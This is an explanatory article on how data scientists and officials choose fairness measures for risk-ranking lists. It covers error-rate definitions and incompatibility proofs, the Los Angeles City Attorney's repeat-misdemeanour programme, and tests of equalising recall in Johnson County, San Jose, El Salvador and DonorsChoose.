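# How data scientists and government officials choose fairness measures together

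## Precision, recall and other ways to measure a prediction's errors

Public agencies use statistical predictions to decide whom to help, inspect or investigate. A city may have only enough money to offer rent support to a few hundred of the families at risk of losing their homes, or only enough inspectors to visit one building in twenty. Data scientists train a computer model on past records, the model gives each person or building a score, and staff work down from the highest scores. Some of the people or buildings they select will not have needed help or inspection, and staff will miss others that did. If these mistakes affect one group, such as women or Black residents, more than another, the model may be unfair. Whether it is judged unfair depends on which mistakes people count and what they divide that count by.

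A fairness measure is a rule for comparing how a model treats different groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, and the same model can pass one and fail another. Choosing among them requires knowledge of what the data can support and the authority to decide whom the programme is for, and one person rarely has both.

The current argument over fairness measures dates from 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people had received a high-risk rating nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes how researchers on educational and employment tests had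 already proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and shown that they could not all hold at once.

### From a label to a list

A model needs a label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a model for an HIV clinic whose staff wanted to know which patients would drop out of treatment. No database records that directly, so the team built the label from appointments. A patient counted as staying in care if they had at least two appointments 90 days apart within 12 months.

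The next step is to rank people by score. The clinic could follow up about 10% of its patients, so its list stopped there. A police department in the same paper wanted to find officers at risk of an adverse incident with the public, and could offer training or counselling to about 10% of its force. In both places, staff and money determined the length of the list, and the score threshold was the score of the last person who fitted. Textbooks often have the analyst pick a threshold first and accept however many people exceed it. When the length of the list is fixed, adding one person means leaving out another.

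Labels are sometimes poor stand-ins for what happened. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) points out that a court score predicts recorded reoffending, while US police at the time cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending therefore did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, every error measure below is distorted.

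### One list, two groups

Take an invented programme with 100 places. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In A 200 people are in need of the service and in B 100 are, so the base rates (the share of each group for whom the outcome occurs) are 20% and 10%. Staff pick the 100 highest scores, which gives A 80 places and B 20. Everyone in each group then falls into one of four cells:

| | In need | Not in need | Total |
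|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | A: 60, B: 15 | A: 20, B: 5 | A: 80, B: 20 |
| Not selected | A: 140, B: 85 | A: 780, B: 895 | A: 920, B: 980 |
| Total | A: 200, B: 100 | A: 800, B: 900 | A: 1,000, B: 1,000 |

The list can contain only two kinds of error. A false positive is a person on the list who is not in need (20 in A, 5 in B), and a false negative is a person in need who is not on the list (140 in A, 85 in B). Almost all error measures divide one of these counts, or the count of correct picks, by different totals. The next table shows each measure for this list and for a second list, on which staff have moved 20 places from A to B. On the second list, A has 60 places, 46 of them correct, and B has 40, 23 of them correct.

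| Measure | Calculation within each group | Highest scores | After moving 20 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct picks ÷ people selected | A 75.0%, B 75.0% | A 76.7%, B 57.5% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong picks ÷ people selected | A 25.0%, B 25.0% | A 23.3%, B 42.5% |
| Recall | Correct picks ÷ people in need | A 30.0%, B 15.0% | A 23.0%, B 23.0% |
| False negative rate | People missed ÷ people in need | A 70.0%, B 85.0% | A 77.0%, B 77.0% |
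| False positive rate | Wrong picks ÷ people not in need | A 2.5%, B 0.6% | A 1.8%, B 1.9% |
| False positive share | Wrong picks ÷ everyone in the group | A 2.0%, B 0.5% | A 1.4%, B 1.7% |
| False omission rate | People missed ÷ people not selected | A 15.2%, B 8.7% | A 16.4%, B 8.0% |

Someone who cares about precision would call the first list fair, because the people it picks from each group are equally likely to be in need. A person in need in group B would disagree, because she is half as likely to get help as a person in need in group A. The second list gives people in need the same chance in both groups, which is the standard of equal recall (also called "equality of opportunity"). But it reduces the number of correct picks from 75 to 69, because it replaces the last 20 people picked from group A, 14 of whom were in need, with the next 20 in group B's ranking, only 8 of whom are.

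Another standard is recall in proportion to base rate, under which a group with twice the rate of need gets twice the recall. The first list meets this standard exactly, with recall of 30% and 15%. Officials who want to narrow an existing gap between the groups might prefer it because it sends more help to the group where the outcome is more common. Demographic parity, a much cruder standard, requires selecting the same share of each group regardless of need, which here would mean 50 places each.

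### What the incompatibility results prove

Could a better list make all the measures equal at once? Chouldechova showed why it generally could not, with some arithmetic on the four cells. In any group, the number of wrong picks equals the number of correct picks times (1 − precision)/precision. The number of correct picks equals recall times the number of people in need. Put these together, divide by the number of people not in need, and the result is

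$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

where $p$ is the base rate. For A on the first list this is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.30, or 2.5%.

If officials require equal precision and equal recall, the second and third factors are the same in both groups. The first is 0.25 in A and 0.11 in B, so A's false positive rate has to be 2.25 times B's. The two rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the list contains no wrong picks, or it reaches nobody in need. In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

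In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about the scores before a threshold is applied to them. They set out three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 turn out to be in need. The average score of people in need should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people not in need.

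The invented example shows how the proof works. Suppose that in both groups, people in need have an average score of $y$ and everyone else has an average score of $x$. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in need there, so $800x + 200y = 200$ in A and $900x + 100y = 100$ in B. The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so the model would have to predict perfectly, giving everyone in need a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and the problem would disappear. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it applies equally to a system of human decision-makers. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

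These theorems rule out exact equality on particular sets of measures, but they do not imply that every gain on one measure must worsen another. Suppose the data scientists in the example obtain better records on group B, and the model now ranks B's members more accurately. A third list might give A 66 places with 50 correct and B 34 places with 25 correct. Recall is 25% in both groups, precision is 76% in A and 74% in B, and the list has 75 correct picks in all, as many as the first list. Both groups are better off than under the second list. The false positive rate remains unequal, at 2% in A and 1% in B, as the equation requires.

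Two groups with different base rates can have equal precision and equal recall, but by Chouldechova's equation their false positive rates must then differ. Guides for officials sometimes get this wrong. An explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, treats equal precision and equal recall as effectively mutually exclusive in this case.

Most agencies also wouldn't ask for exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. This doesn't establish how much room there is at the tolerances people actually use. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps of up to five percentage points in precision, false positive rate and false negative rate. They found that many combinations were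 still arithmetically possible when base rates were less than 20 points apart. A shorter list can also help, because precision tends to rise towards the top of a well-calibrated ranking.

They then looked for such lists in five real datasets. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the rural and urban base rates were 40% and 28%, suitable lists existed at sizes from 5% to 90% of the students. For the German exam, with base rates of 27% and 9%, no suitable list existed at any size. These searches used the true outcomes to assemble the lists, so a model predicting in advance might not find a suitable list even where one exists.

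Whether a list passes can also depend on whether the tolerance is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The third list above passes a five-point tolerance on all three measures, but its false positive rates differ by a factor of two. The Aequitas toolkit compares groups by ratios and gives the "80% rule" as one example of a limit, under which a group's rate should be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. The third list fails that rule. When a programme selects few people, false positive rates are tiny in every group, so a tolerance in percentage points hardly constrains them.

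In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) proved that, for fixed lists, there is no upper limit on the loss of correct picks from requiring equal recall when the model can identify people in need much better in one group than in the other. Suppose the scores in group B were worthless, so that picking from B was like drawing names at random and each place had a 10% chance of being correct. Equal recall would mean giving B about 79 places, with 8 correct, and A the other 21, with about 16 correct. Recall would be 8% in both groups, and the programme would reach 24 people in need, whereas A's first 80 places alone had reached 60. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a softer standard that limits the loss. For each group, it counts only the people in need whom the programme could have reached by giving that group every place. Data from real programmes would be needed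 to tell how often they resemble the bad case.

An agency also can't avoid choosing among fairness criteria by testing for all of them. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one, provided the groups' data differ in some way, even if their base rates are equal. The violated criterion may only reflect a statistical difference that nobody considers unjust. But passing an audit can't show that a model is fair in general, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

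### Whose errors count, and who decides

Before releasing Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues had data scientists and policymakers try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on how to connect them to their problem. The team, then at the University of Chicago, responded by designing a decision tree with policymakers. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) presents a revised framework. *The Fairness Handbook* (openresearch.amsterdam, 2022), a City of Amsterdam guide, contains a full version with plain-language explanations.

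The tree begins with a choice between representation and errors. If officials only want each group to have its share of places, they choose between equal numbers and numbers in proportion to population, and the tree ends there. If they care about errors, they next decide whether they trust the labels. If they don't, error rates mean little, and the tree leads to counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether the prediction for a person would change if they had belonged to another group.

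For those who do trust the labels, the main fork is between assistive and punitive programmes. In an assistive programme selection brings help, such as housing support for people at risk of homelessness. In a punitive one it brings a burden, such as an inspection that may end in a fine. False negatives do the harm in the first case, because people go without help they needed, and false positives do it in the second. What remains is to decide whose experience the groups should share:

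| Programme | Group of most concern | Measure to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone | False positive share |
| Punitive | People selected | False discovery rate |
| Punitive | People who should not have been selected | False positive rate |
| Assistive, with places for a small fraction of those in need | People in need | Recall |
| Assistive, with places for most of those in need | Everyone | People missed ÷ everyone in the group |
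| Assistive, with places for most of those in need | People not selected | False omission rate |
| Assistive, with places for most of those in need | People in need | False negative rate |

The handbook illustrates the punitive rows with bail. A resident who knows only her race might ask how likely she is to be wrongly denied bail. The false positive share measures this, and Amsterdam later chose it for its check on welfare applications. A person already in a cell would ask how many of those denied bail are innocent. Somebody who should get bail would want the false positive rate. All three concerns are reasonable, and a model can address one without addressing another.

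Short assistive lists have their own row because the false omission rate is a poor measure for them. Saleiro and colleagues first used it for such a list when they audited a programme with 150 places for roughly 400,000 people, and reported that the rate for African Americans was 1.6 times that for white people. Rodolfa and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later rejected the measure for lists this short, because when almost nobody is selected, the false omission rate is close to the base rate whoever is chosen. In the invented example, even if all 100 places went to A and every pick were correct, A's false omission rate would be 11.1% and B's 10%, so no list of that size can make them equal.

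They preferred recall to the false negative rate for a more practical reason. The two always add up to 100%, so equalising one across groups equalises the other, but the ratios between groups can be very different. On the first list, B's recall is half of A's, while B's false negative rate is only 1.2 times A's, which would pass the 80% rule. The same gap can therefore look serious or negligible depending on which measure an auditor reports. Los Angeles chose recall for its programme on repeat misdemeanour cases.

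The tree doesn't always lead to a single answer. In the police project, being flagged meant extra training or counselling, which an officer might see as support or as a mark against him, and Saleiro and colleagues examined both false discovery and false omission rates. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) questions the whole approach, arguing that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. In the example, moving to equal recall means that 8 more people in need get help in B and 14 fewer in A. If A is the poorer group, which would be consistent with its higher base rate, the change takes help away from the group with the greater need.

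Most of the questions on the tree are not technical. Whether an intervention helps or hurts depends on what staff do with the list. Whether it is worse to wrongly accuse people or to wrongly overlook them is a judgement about the programme's purpose, and officials can be held to account for that judgement in a way that a contractor cannot. Rodolfa and colleagues describe how to weigh equity, efficiency and cost as a question that is "fundamentally one of policy and judgment". The Bipartisan Policy Center goes further and would have everyone the model affects decide how serious each kind of error is. The Amsterdam handbook recommends that data scientists, decision-makers and a representative sample of the people affected meet to look at simulated results.

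But officials can't do this well from principle alone. Only the data scientists can tell them what the base rates are, how many correct picks each group yields at each list length, and so whether equal recall would mean six fewer correct picks or fifty fewer. They can also say when a gap is too small to mean anything. B's recall on the first list is based on 15 people, and three more or fewer would change it by three percentage points.

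Data scientists and officials need to judge together whether a dataset's labels can be trusted. Records of arrests or investigations seem to deserve less trust than the handbook suggests giving the labels in most datasets. A data scientist can check such records for gaps and inconsistencies, but the attorney or caseworker is often the one who knows which neighbourhoods the police patrol and which complaints nobody writes down.

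## The Los Angeles City Attorney's programme for repeat misdemeanour cases

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office prosecutes misdemeanours such as trespassing, petty theft and minor drug offences, and it sees many of the same defendants repeatedly. In 2014 California voters passed Proposition 47, which reduced many felonies to misdemeanours. According to *A Los Angeles prosecutor tries to keep addicts out of court* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), few people went to jail for these offences, and most ended up with a longer criminal record and worse prospects. Mike Feuer, then the City Attorney, wanted another approach, so his office set up a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit, known as R2D2, to stop people from repeatedly returning to court.

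The unit worked with data scientists from the University of Chicago on a model to predict who would be back soon. Nearly everything public about the project comes from a 2020 case study by Rodolfa and colleagues. Jamie Larson, a prosecutor in the unit who had worked in health services before law school, co-wrote it, so it is a joint account by the unit and the data scientists, not an outsider's assessment.

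### Why the unit needed a list

The unit wanted to offer people social services in place of the usual sentence. An attorney could divert a case from court, agree to a plea on condition that the defendant entered treatment, or ask for a sentence that would take effect only if the defendant dropped out of treatment. Each plan had to fit the person, so someone had to read the old cases, work out whether the underlying problem was addiction, mental illness or homelessness, and find a service with room.

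Attorneys with heavy caseloads rarely have time to do this when a new case arrives. The office's records were also so poorly linked that an attorney might not realise a defendant had been there before. The unit therefore had to prepare plans for people who did not yet have a new case. It needed to predict who would return, because several hundred thousand people had been through the system and most of them would not be back in the next few months.

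The list had 150 places because that was how many people the unit's staff could realistically prepare plans for. The data scientists took this number as given and looked for the model that would fill the places best.

The best choice of 150 people had to be both efficient and equitable. Efficiency meant including as many people as possible who would return, because a plan for someone who never comes back is wasted work. The office and the researchers used "equity" to mean improving outcomes in communities that services had neglected and reducing existing disparities in criminal justice. These goals can conflict, since choosing the 150 people with the highest scores may reach a much larger share of those who would return in one racial group than in another.

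### Old records and an imperfect label

The team had the office's records from 1995 to 2017. The records had identifiers for cases but not for people, so the team could not look up how many times a defendant had been charged. It had to work out which cases involved the same person by probabilistic matching, in which software compares details such as names and dates of birth across pairs of records, estimates how likely each pair is to match, and links the pairs that seem close enough.

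Matching errors can split one person's record or merge the records of two people, and both affect the model. If one clerk enters a woman's two surnames and another enters only the last, the software may treat her as two people. Each record then shows a shorter history than she really has, and both probably get lower scores. Her next case may also be added to only one of the records, so that the other wrongly shows she never returned. If the software instead merges two men with the same name and similar birthdays, the combined record looks worse than either man's own. These errors could be more common in some ethnic groups than in others, because naming customs differ and some surnames are much more common. A gap in recall between groups could then come partly from the matching.

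The label was whether a person had a new case within six months. This measures contact with the justice system rather than crime itself, so two people who behave the same way can have very different records if officers patrol one person's street every night and rarely visit the other's.

This would be a serious objection to the model if the programme punished people. Rodolfa and colleagues thought the label was acceptable here because the programme offers help, and because contact with the system was what the unit wanted to prevent. Someone whom the police keep arresting for no good reason also needs a way out of the courts, perhaps more than someone who did break the law. If over-policing raises a person's score, an attorney prepares a plan for them.

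I think of this as a sound argument with one large assumption underneath it, namely that being on the list does people good.

 

The argument holds only if the plans are better for defendants than what would otherwise happen and the office uses the list for nothing else.

Even then, who misses out depends on the label. Addiction may be just as common in a neighbourhood that police ignore, but its residents don't build up court cases, so they don't get plans. That is fine if the only aim is to keep people out of court, but the unit seems to have also wanted to get treatment to those who need it. Speaking about another of the unit's programmes, Larson told the Los Angeles Times that the measure she cared about most was whether people were using services "they would not have accessed otherwise".

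A model trained on new cases doesn't predict how much someone would benefit from a plan. The person most likely to return might have turned down treatment for ten years, while someone ranked lower might accept it right away. To rank people by benefit, the team would have needed records of who had received such plans and how they fared, but the unit was new and had hardly any.

### How well the model picked

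Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 had a new case within six months, a precision of 73%. The base rate was 4.4%, so 150 people chosen at random would have included about seven who did. When the team tried the model on later data, 104 of the top 150 had a new case, or 69%.

The later test matters because analysts usually compare many models and keep the one that does best, and part of its lead may be luck. A drop of five correct picks is small. With only 150 people, chance could easily move precision by seven percentage points in either direction, so the model may have been equally good in both periods.

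Random selection is an easy standard to beat, though. An attorney with linked records could also do far better than chance by picking people who had several cases in the past year. Some of the project's value may therefore have come from linking the records, which let the office see a person's history in one place.

### Why the team chose recall

The team's decision tree leads to recall for assistive programmes with very few places, such as this one. The Los Angeles numbers show why the alternatives were of so little use. In the test data, 18,374 people returned, which at a base rate of 4.4% implies a population of about 418,000. The unit could choose 150 of them. The table compares the model's list with the worst and best possible lists.

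| List of 150 people | People missed | False omission rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pick wrong | 18,374 | 4.40% | 0% |
| The model's list | 18,265 | 4.38% | 0.59% |
| Every pick correct | 18,224 | 4.37% | 0.82% |

Because the list is very short, the false omission rate hardly depends on who is on it. The rates for a useless list and a perfect one differ by about 0.04 percentage points. If 6% of one group and 3% of another return, an auditor would report that the first group's false omission rate was twice the second's, and the office could not change that with 150 places.

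Here, a gap in recall between groups almost disappears when measured by the false negative rate. If recall is 0.8% in one group and 0.4% in another, the false negative rates are 99.2% and 99.6%. The false positive rate is close to zero for every group, since only 41 people were wrongly picked out of about 399,000 who didn't return.

Precision varies, but groups can have equal precision and still have very unequal chances of getting help, as the first list in the invented programme showed. Recall reflects this difference, and the unit can change the difference by moving a few places.

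The 0.8% ceiling also limited how far the programme could advance its equity goal. The model's list reached 109 of 18,374 people, so even if every plan had worked perfectly, the number of people returning would have fallen by only 0.6%. Dividing 150 places fairly matters to the people who might get one, but it could not have visibly changed racial disparities across the city's courts.

### Dividing the places between groups

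To equalise recall, the team needed to decide how many of the 150 places each group should get. Their method relies on a simple property of ranked lists: as staff go further down a group's ranking, the share of its returning people whom they have reached can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall. The procedure goes like this:

1. Take a past date for which the outcomes are already known, and rank the people in each group by score.
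2. Go down each ranking and note, at every name, the group's recall up to that point.
3. Merge the rankings in order of recall, lowest first, and stop when the list is full.
4. Count how many names came from each group. When making a new list, take that many of the highest current scores from each group.

In the invented programme with 100 places, recall reaches 23% at the 60th name in group A and at the 40th name in group B. Giving A 60 places and B 40 therefore fills the programme and makes recall equal in both groups.

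The only change needed to make recall proportional to base rate is to divide each group's recall by its base rate before merging. Group A has a base rate of 20% and reaches 30% recall at its 80th name, which gives 1.5. Group B has a base rate of 10% and reaches 15% recall at its 20th name, which also gives 1.5. The list now has 80 people from A and 20 from B.

The method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the score threshold, which then differs between groups. Whether a US public agency may lawfully set different thresholds by race is disputed. The team sets the group sizes using past data on people whose outcomes it knows, then applies them to people whose outcomes it doesn't know, so recall on the new list will be only roughly equal across groups. Because the list has about 109 correct picks spread over several groups, a few people can noticeably change a group's recall.

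### Four options for the office

Rodolfa and colleagues gave the office four options. It could choose equal recall or recall in proportion to base rate, each with either the existing 150 places or a longer list. The longer lists had 218 and 228 places.

The two standards affect disparities differently. For example, there might be two groups of 100,000 people, in which 6,000 and 3,000 would otherwise return, and a programme that reaches 90 of those people. Equal recall means reaching 60 in the first group and 30 in the second, or 1% of those who would return in each group. If all the plans work, 5,940 and 2,970 people return, and the first group's return rate remains twice the second's. Recall in proportion to base rate means reaching 72 and 18 people instead. Then 5,928 and 2,982 people return, and the ratio between the groups' return rates falls to 1.99.

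If the plans work equally well in every group, equal recall leaves the relative gap unchanged, while the proportional standard narrows it very slightly. But under that standard, a person in the second group who is about to return has half the chance of getting a plan.

The quality of the label also matters more under the proportional standard. If a group's base rate is high partly because police patrol its neighbourhoods heavily, the standard gives that group more places in the programme. Officials could defend this as compensation for unequal enforcement, or worry that services are going where police patrol most. They can't settle the question from the records, which don't show how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

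Rebalancing the 150-place list lowered precision slightly, from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct picks to 106. That loss of three is smaller than the loss of five between the original test and the later one. It was small because the method changes only the bottom of each group's list. The people who lose places are the lowest-scoring of those selected, and their replacements' scores are only a little lower.

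With a longer list, staff can keep everyone who was on the original list and add people from the groups with lower recall until their recall catches up. This takes more staff time, since 218 plans are 45% more work than 150, and 228 are 52% more. The unit had chosen 150 because that was all it could manage, so proposing these options meant arguing for a bigger budget.

### What the attorneys decided

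The data scientists treated the final choice as the office's to make. They report discussing the programme's goals and the options with the attorneys, and say these discussions informed the choice of recall. Very little else about the discussions is on record, which limits what readers can learn from the case about how officials and data scientists reach agreement. The record doesn't show whether any attorney argued for a different measure, how the attorneys felt about giving up three correct picks, or whether those who would have to write the plans saw it differently from those who ran the unit.

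There is also no sign that defendants or former defendants had a say in choosing the fairness measure. The same unit had, however, consulted such people about LA DOOR, a programme that sends nurses, therapists and case managers to people living on the street. *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR* (Labriola, Sobol and colleagues, 2023), a RAND report, describes surveys and focus groups with people who had been through the justice system, and an advisory committee whose meetings were open to the public.

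According to Rodolfa and colleagues, the office was "implementing the system internally" in January 2020. There appears to be no later public report on which option it chose, whether attorneys used the list, or whether the plans kept anyone out of court.

LA DOOR is much better documented, and readers could easily mistake its results for the model's. The unit chose where to send the team by looking at arrest data and talking to the police about areas with many drug arrests and many homeless people. Clients joined after meeting outreach workers there, on their own, or through word of mouth. Labriola and colleagues describe no ranking of individuals by predicted risk. The programme enrolled 1,102 people between January 2020 and February 2023, and the Los Angeles Mayor's Office (2022) recorded a plan to serve at least 850 more by 2026.

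The evaluation of LA DOOR shows how hard it would have been to measure the effect of the predictive list. Only 5% of LA DOOR clients had a new conviction within 12 months, while 73% of the people on the list had a new case within six months. These figures are not directly comparable, because a conviction is a different outcome from a new case and the two groups were different. The evaluators had no data on new arrests and no comparison group, and they concluded that the programme was not collecting adequate information on reoffending.

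The predictive list would also have looked less accurate as the programme succeeded. If a plan kept someone out of court, the data would count that person as a wrong pick, lowering the list's precision. A model retrained on those records would have treated the people the unit had helped as low-risk all along. The office could have avoided this by comparing people just above the threshold with people just below it, or by drawing lots among those near it, but it would have had to arrange this before the programme started.

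The model predicted who would have a new case, which depends on whom the police arrest, and arrests also changed after the model was built. It was trained on cases up to 2017, and the pandemic reached Los Angeles about two months after the case study came out. Labriola and colleagues found that arrests for the drug offences covered by Proposition 47 then became so rare in LA DOOR's areas that diversion at the point of arrest nearly stopped. Their data included only 21 clients diverted this way.

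### Do wrong picks do any harm?

The choice of recall assumes that a false positive does little harm in this programme. This is mostly true of the list as the unit designed it. The 41 people whom the model wrongly picked had no new case in the following six months, so there was nothing to divert them from and no plea to negotiate. An attorney would have prepared a plan that went unused, and the person might never have known about it. The harm is indirect, because the work on those 41 plans could have gone to people who did return.

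Error rates don't show whether the people who are correctly selected benefit. Since few people go to jail for these misdemeanours, months of compulsory treatment may be a heavier burden than the ordinary penalty, and someone who drops out of a conditional plea can end up worse off than if the unit had never selected them. The plan also depends on services that may be full. Among LA DOOR clients with the relevant need, only 36% got mental health care and 32% got treatment for addiction. LA DOOR's dedicated housing shrank from 29 beds to eight in 2022. If plans often fail for lack of a bed or a therapist, being selected is worth less than the fairness measure implies.

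A bigger concern is what happens to the list itself, because it gives prosecutors a ranking of the people most likely to return to court. *Predictive Prosecution* (2016) describes some offices elsewhere that have used such lists for the opposite purpose. They have warned the people listed about future offences, then followed up with tougher decisions on bail, charges and sentences.

Los Angeles police kept a list of "chronic offenders", and WOSU (2018) reported activists' complaint that its formula counted how often officers had stopped a person, which partly reflects where officers patrol. The City Attorney's label has much the same weakness, but people on the unit's list whom officers had stopped too often could expect an offer of help rather than the increased police attention that those on the police list could expect.

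In a 2015 project, the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office (2015) planned to use risk assessments to decide which people with misdemeanour citations qualified for an alternative to prosecution. LA DOOR barred people with certain criminal histories from its housing. A long record or a high score could therefore bring someone to the unit's attention and also disqualify them from some of its services.

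Nothing in the model prevents the office from using its list for another purpose, and the public record doesn't describe any rule against doing so. The City Attorney is an elected official with wide powers, and *The Most Overlooked But Wide-Reaching Office on the Los Angeles Ballot* (French, 2026) described the 2026 race as a "stark choice" between two candidates. A new City Attorney could take a list that a predecessor built to help people and use it to oppose their bail. The 41 people wrongly picked would then have the most reason to complain, and the office would need to compare false discovery rates between groups, which none of the four options was designed to equalise.

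## Tests of whether equal recall costs precision elsewhere

Equalising recall reduced the number of correct picks on the Los Angeles list from 109 to 106. This was one programme and one model, so the difference could have been luck. But there is good reason to expect some loss if scores are calibrated, because the people with the highest scores are then the most likely to be in need, and any other list of the same length will contain fewer correct picks on average. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives a common form of this argument, which is that setting different thresholds for different groups lowers accuracy for at least one of them when scores are calibrated. The argument doesn't establish the size of the loss, which could be anything from one pick in a thousand to half the list.

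In *Machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani measured the loss in four more settings. Rodolfa and Ghani had worked on the Los Angeles model. Three of the settings were projects their group had carried out with Johnson County in Kansas, the city of San Jose in California, and El Salvador's Ministry of Education. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers ask for donations to classroom projects.

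### Four programmes with too few places

| Setting | Outcome predicted | Number in the data | Base rate | List size | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Jail booking within 12 months, among people with mental health needs who had left jail in the past three years | 61,192 people | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose | Housing violation within a year | 4,593 properties | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhoods with median income above and below $55,000 |
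| El Salvador | Student not returning to school the next year | 801,242 students | 25% | 10,000 | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within four months | 210,310 projects | 24% | 1,000 | Schools with higher and lower poverty |

In the three government projects, the agency's staff or budget limited the length of the list. Johnson County's mental health team could contact about 500 people in four months. The lists were small compared with the need. In El Salvador, the team ranked about 300,000 students a year in the state of San Salvador, of whom roughly 75,000 would leave school. Even a perfect list of 10,000 could reach only 13% of those who would leave.

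The team compared recall in all four settings because it regarded each programme as assistive. That is debatable for San Jose, because an inspection protects tenants, but the owner may see it as a burden and would care more about false positives.

### Testing on later years

Anyone can make recall equal on old data, since the outcomes are already known. The harder question is whether the same division of places works for people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani imitated this by moving through the records in order:

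1. Train many models on people as they stood at one past date, using the outcomes that followed.
2. Score people at a later date, whose outcomes are also known. Choose the model with the highest precision, and count how many places each group needs for recall to be equal.
3. Retrain the model on these newer records and score people at a still later date. Take the fixed number from each group, then check which of them had the outcome.

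They repeated this for ten periods in Johnson County, ten at DonorsChoose, nine in San Jose and five in El Salvador. Step 3 carries over each group's number of places instead of its score threshold, because scores can drift between periods and the same thresholds might then select 450 people or 600.

They compared three ways of filling the list. The first took the highest scores regardless of group. The second used one model but divided the places between groups to equalise recall, as in Los Angeles. The third, a composite, picked the best-performing model for each group and divided the places in the same way.

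### What happened to recall and precision

The team began with Johnson County and a single test period, from April 2018 to April 2019. Before adjustment, every model it tried had a substantial gap in recall between white and non-white people. Dividing the list's places between the two groups to equalize recall lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. On a list of 500, the average loss was less than one correct pick, and the change was typically about four picks in either direction. Some models became slightly more precise.

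The other settings gave similar results. The size of the gap before adjustment varied widely:

| Setting | Recall before adjustment | Recall after dividing places |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | About 50% higher for white people than for others | Close to equal |
| San Jose | Higher in richer neighbourhoods | Much closer to equal |
| El Salvador | A gap of as much as 250% between over-age students and others | Much closer to equal |
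| DonorsChoose | A considerable gap by school poverty | Much closer to equal |

The team found no noticeable loss of precision in any of the four settings. The El Salvador result is the least certain because it is based on five yearly groups of students, one of which had only a small gap to begin with.

In Johnson County, the team also looked at three groups at once. Before adjustment, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. After adjustment, it was about equal. For Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, the adjustment worked on average, but its results varied more from one period to the next.

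To check whether the result depended on having 500 places, the team repeated the Johnson County test with shorter and longer lists. Precision was almost the same with and without the adjustment at every length. The single model also reduced the gaps for both Black and Hispanic people at every length, but the composite did worse on short lists, especially for Hispanic people.

The composite seems to have done worse because a model chosen on a small group can look better than it is. Suppose 100 people in a group will return to jail, and equal recall means reaching ten of them. If the chosen model appears to have a precision of 80%, the group gets 12 or 13 places, but if its precision on new people is really 50%, only about six of those places go to people who will return to jail. When the team resampled the data to vary the Hispanic share of the population from 5% to 38%, the composite caught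 up with the single model once that share passed 20%.

### Looking for a fairer model

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), a companion study, tested other ways to close the recall gap in the same four settings. One was to train many models and choose one with a smaller gap. At DonorsChoose, this removed the gap but lost nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, it lost a lot of precision and still left recall 27% higher for one group on average. In San Jose, it didn't reduce the gap.

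This method works only if the team happens to have already trained a model with a small recall gap, and that model may have a small gap only because it ranks everybody badly. An official who sees only these results would conclude that fairness requires giving up a lot of precision, when the same data allow a solution that gives up much less.

Changing the training data did not reliably narrow the gap in recall. Removing race from the Johnson County records slightly widened the gap on average. Some versions of resampling, which repeats or drops training examples to change the balance between groups, helped at DonorsChoose and in El Salvador, but none of those tried in Johnson County or San Jose did.

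Lamba and colleagues also tried a method that penalises unequal false negative rates during training. It reduced the gap slightly in three settings and widened it considerably in El Salvador. They think this happened because the method equalises errors at the model's usual threshold, a score of about 0.5, while an agency with 500 places needs them to be equal when the cutoff is the 500th name on the list. Only the approaches that divided the places between groups worked consistently.

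### Why moving places can be cheap

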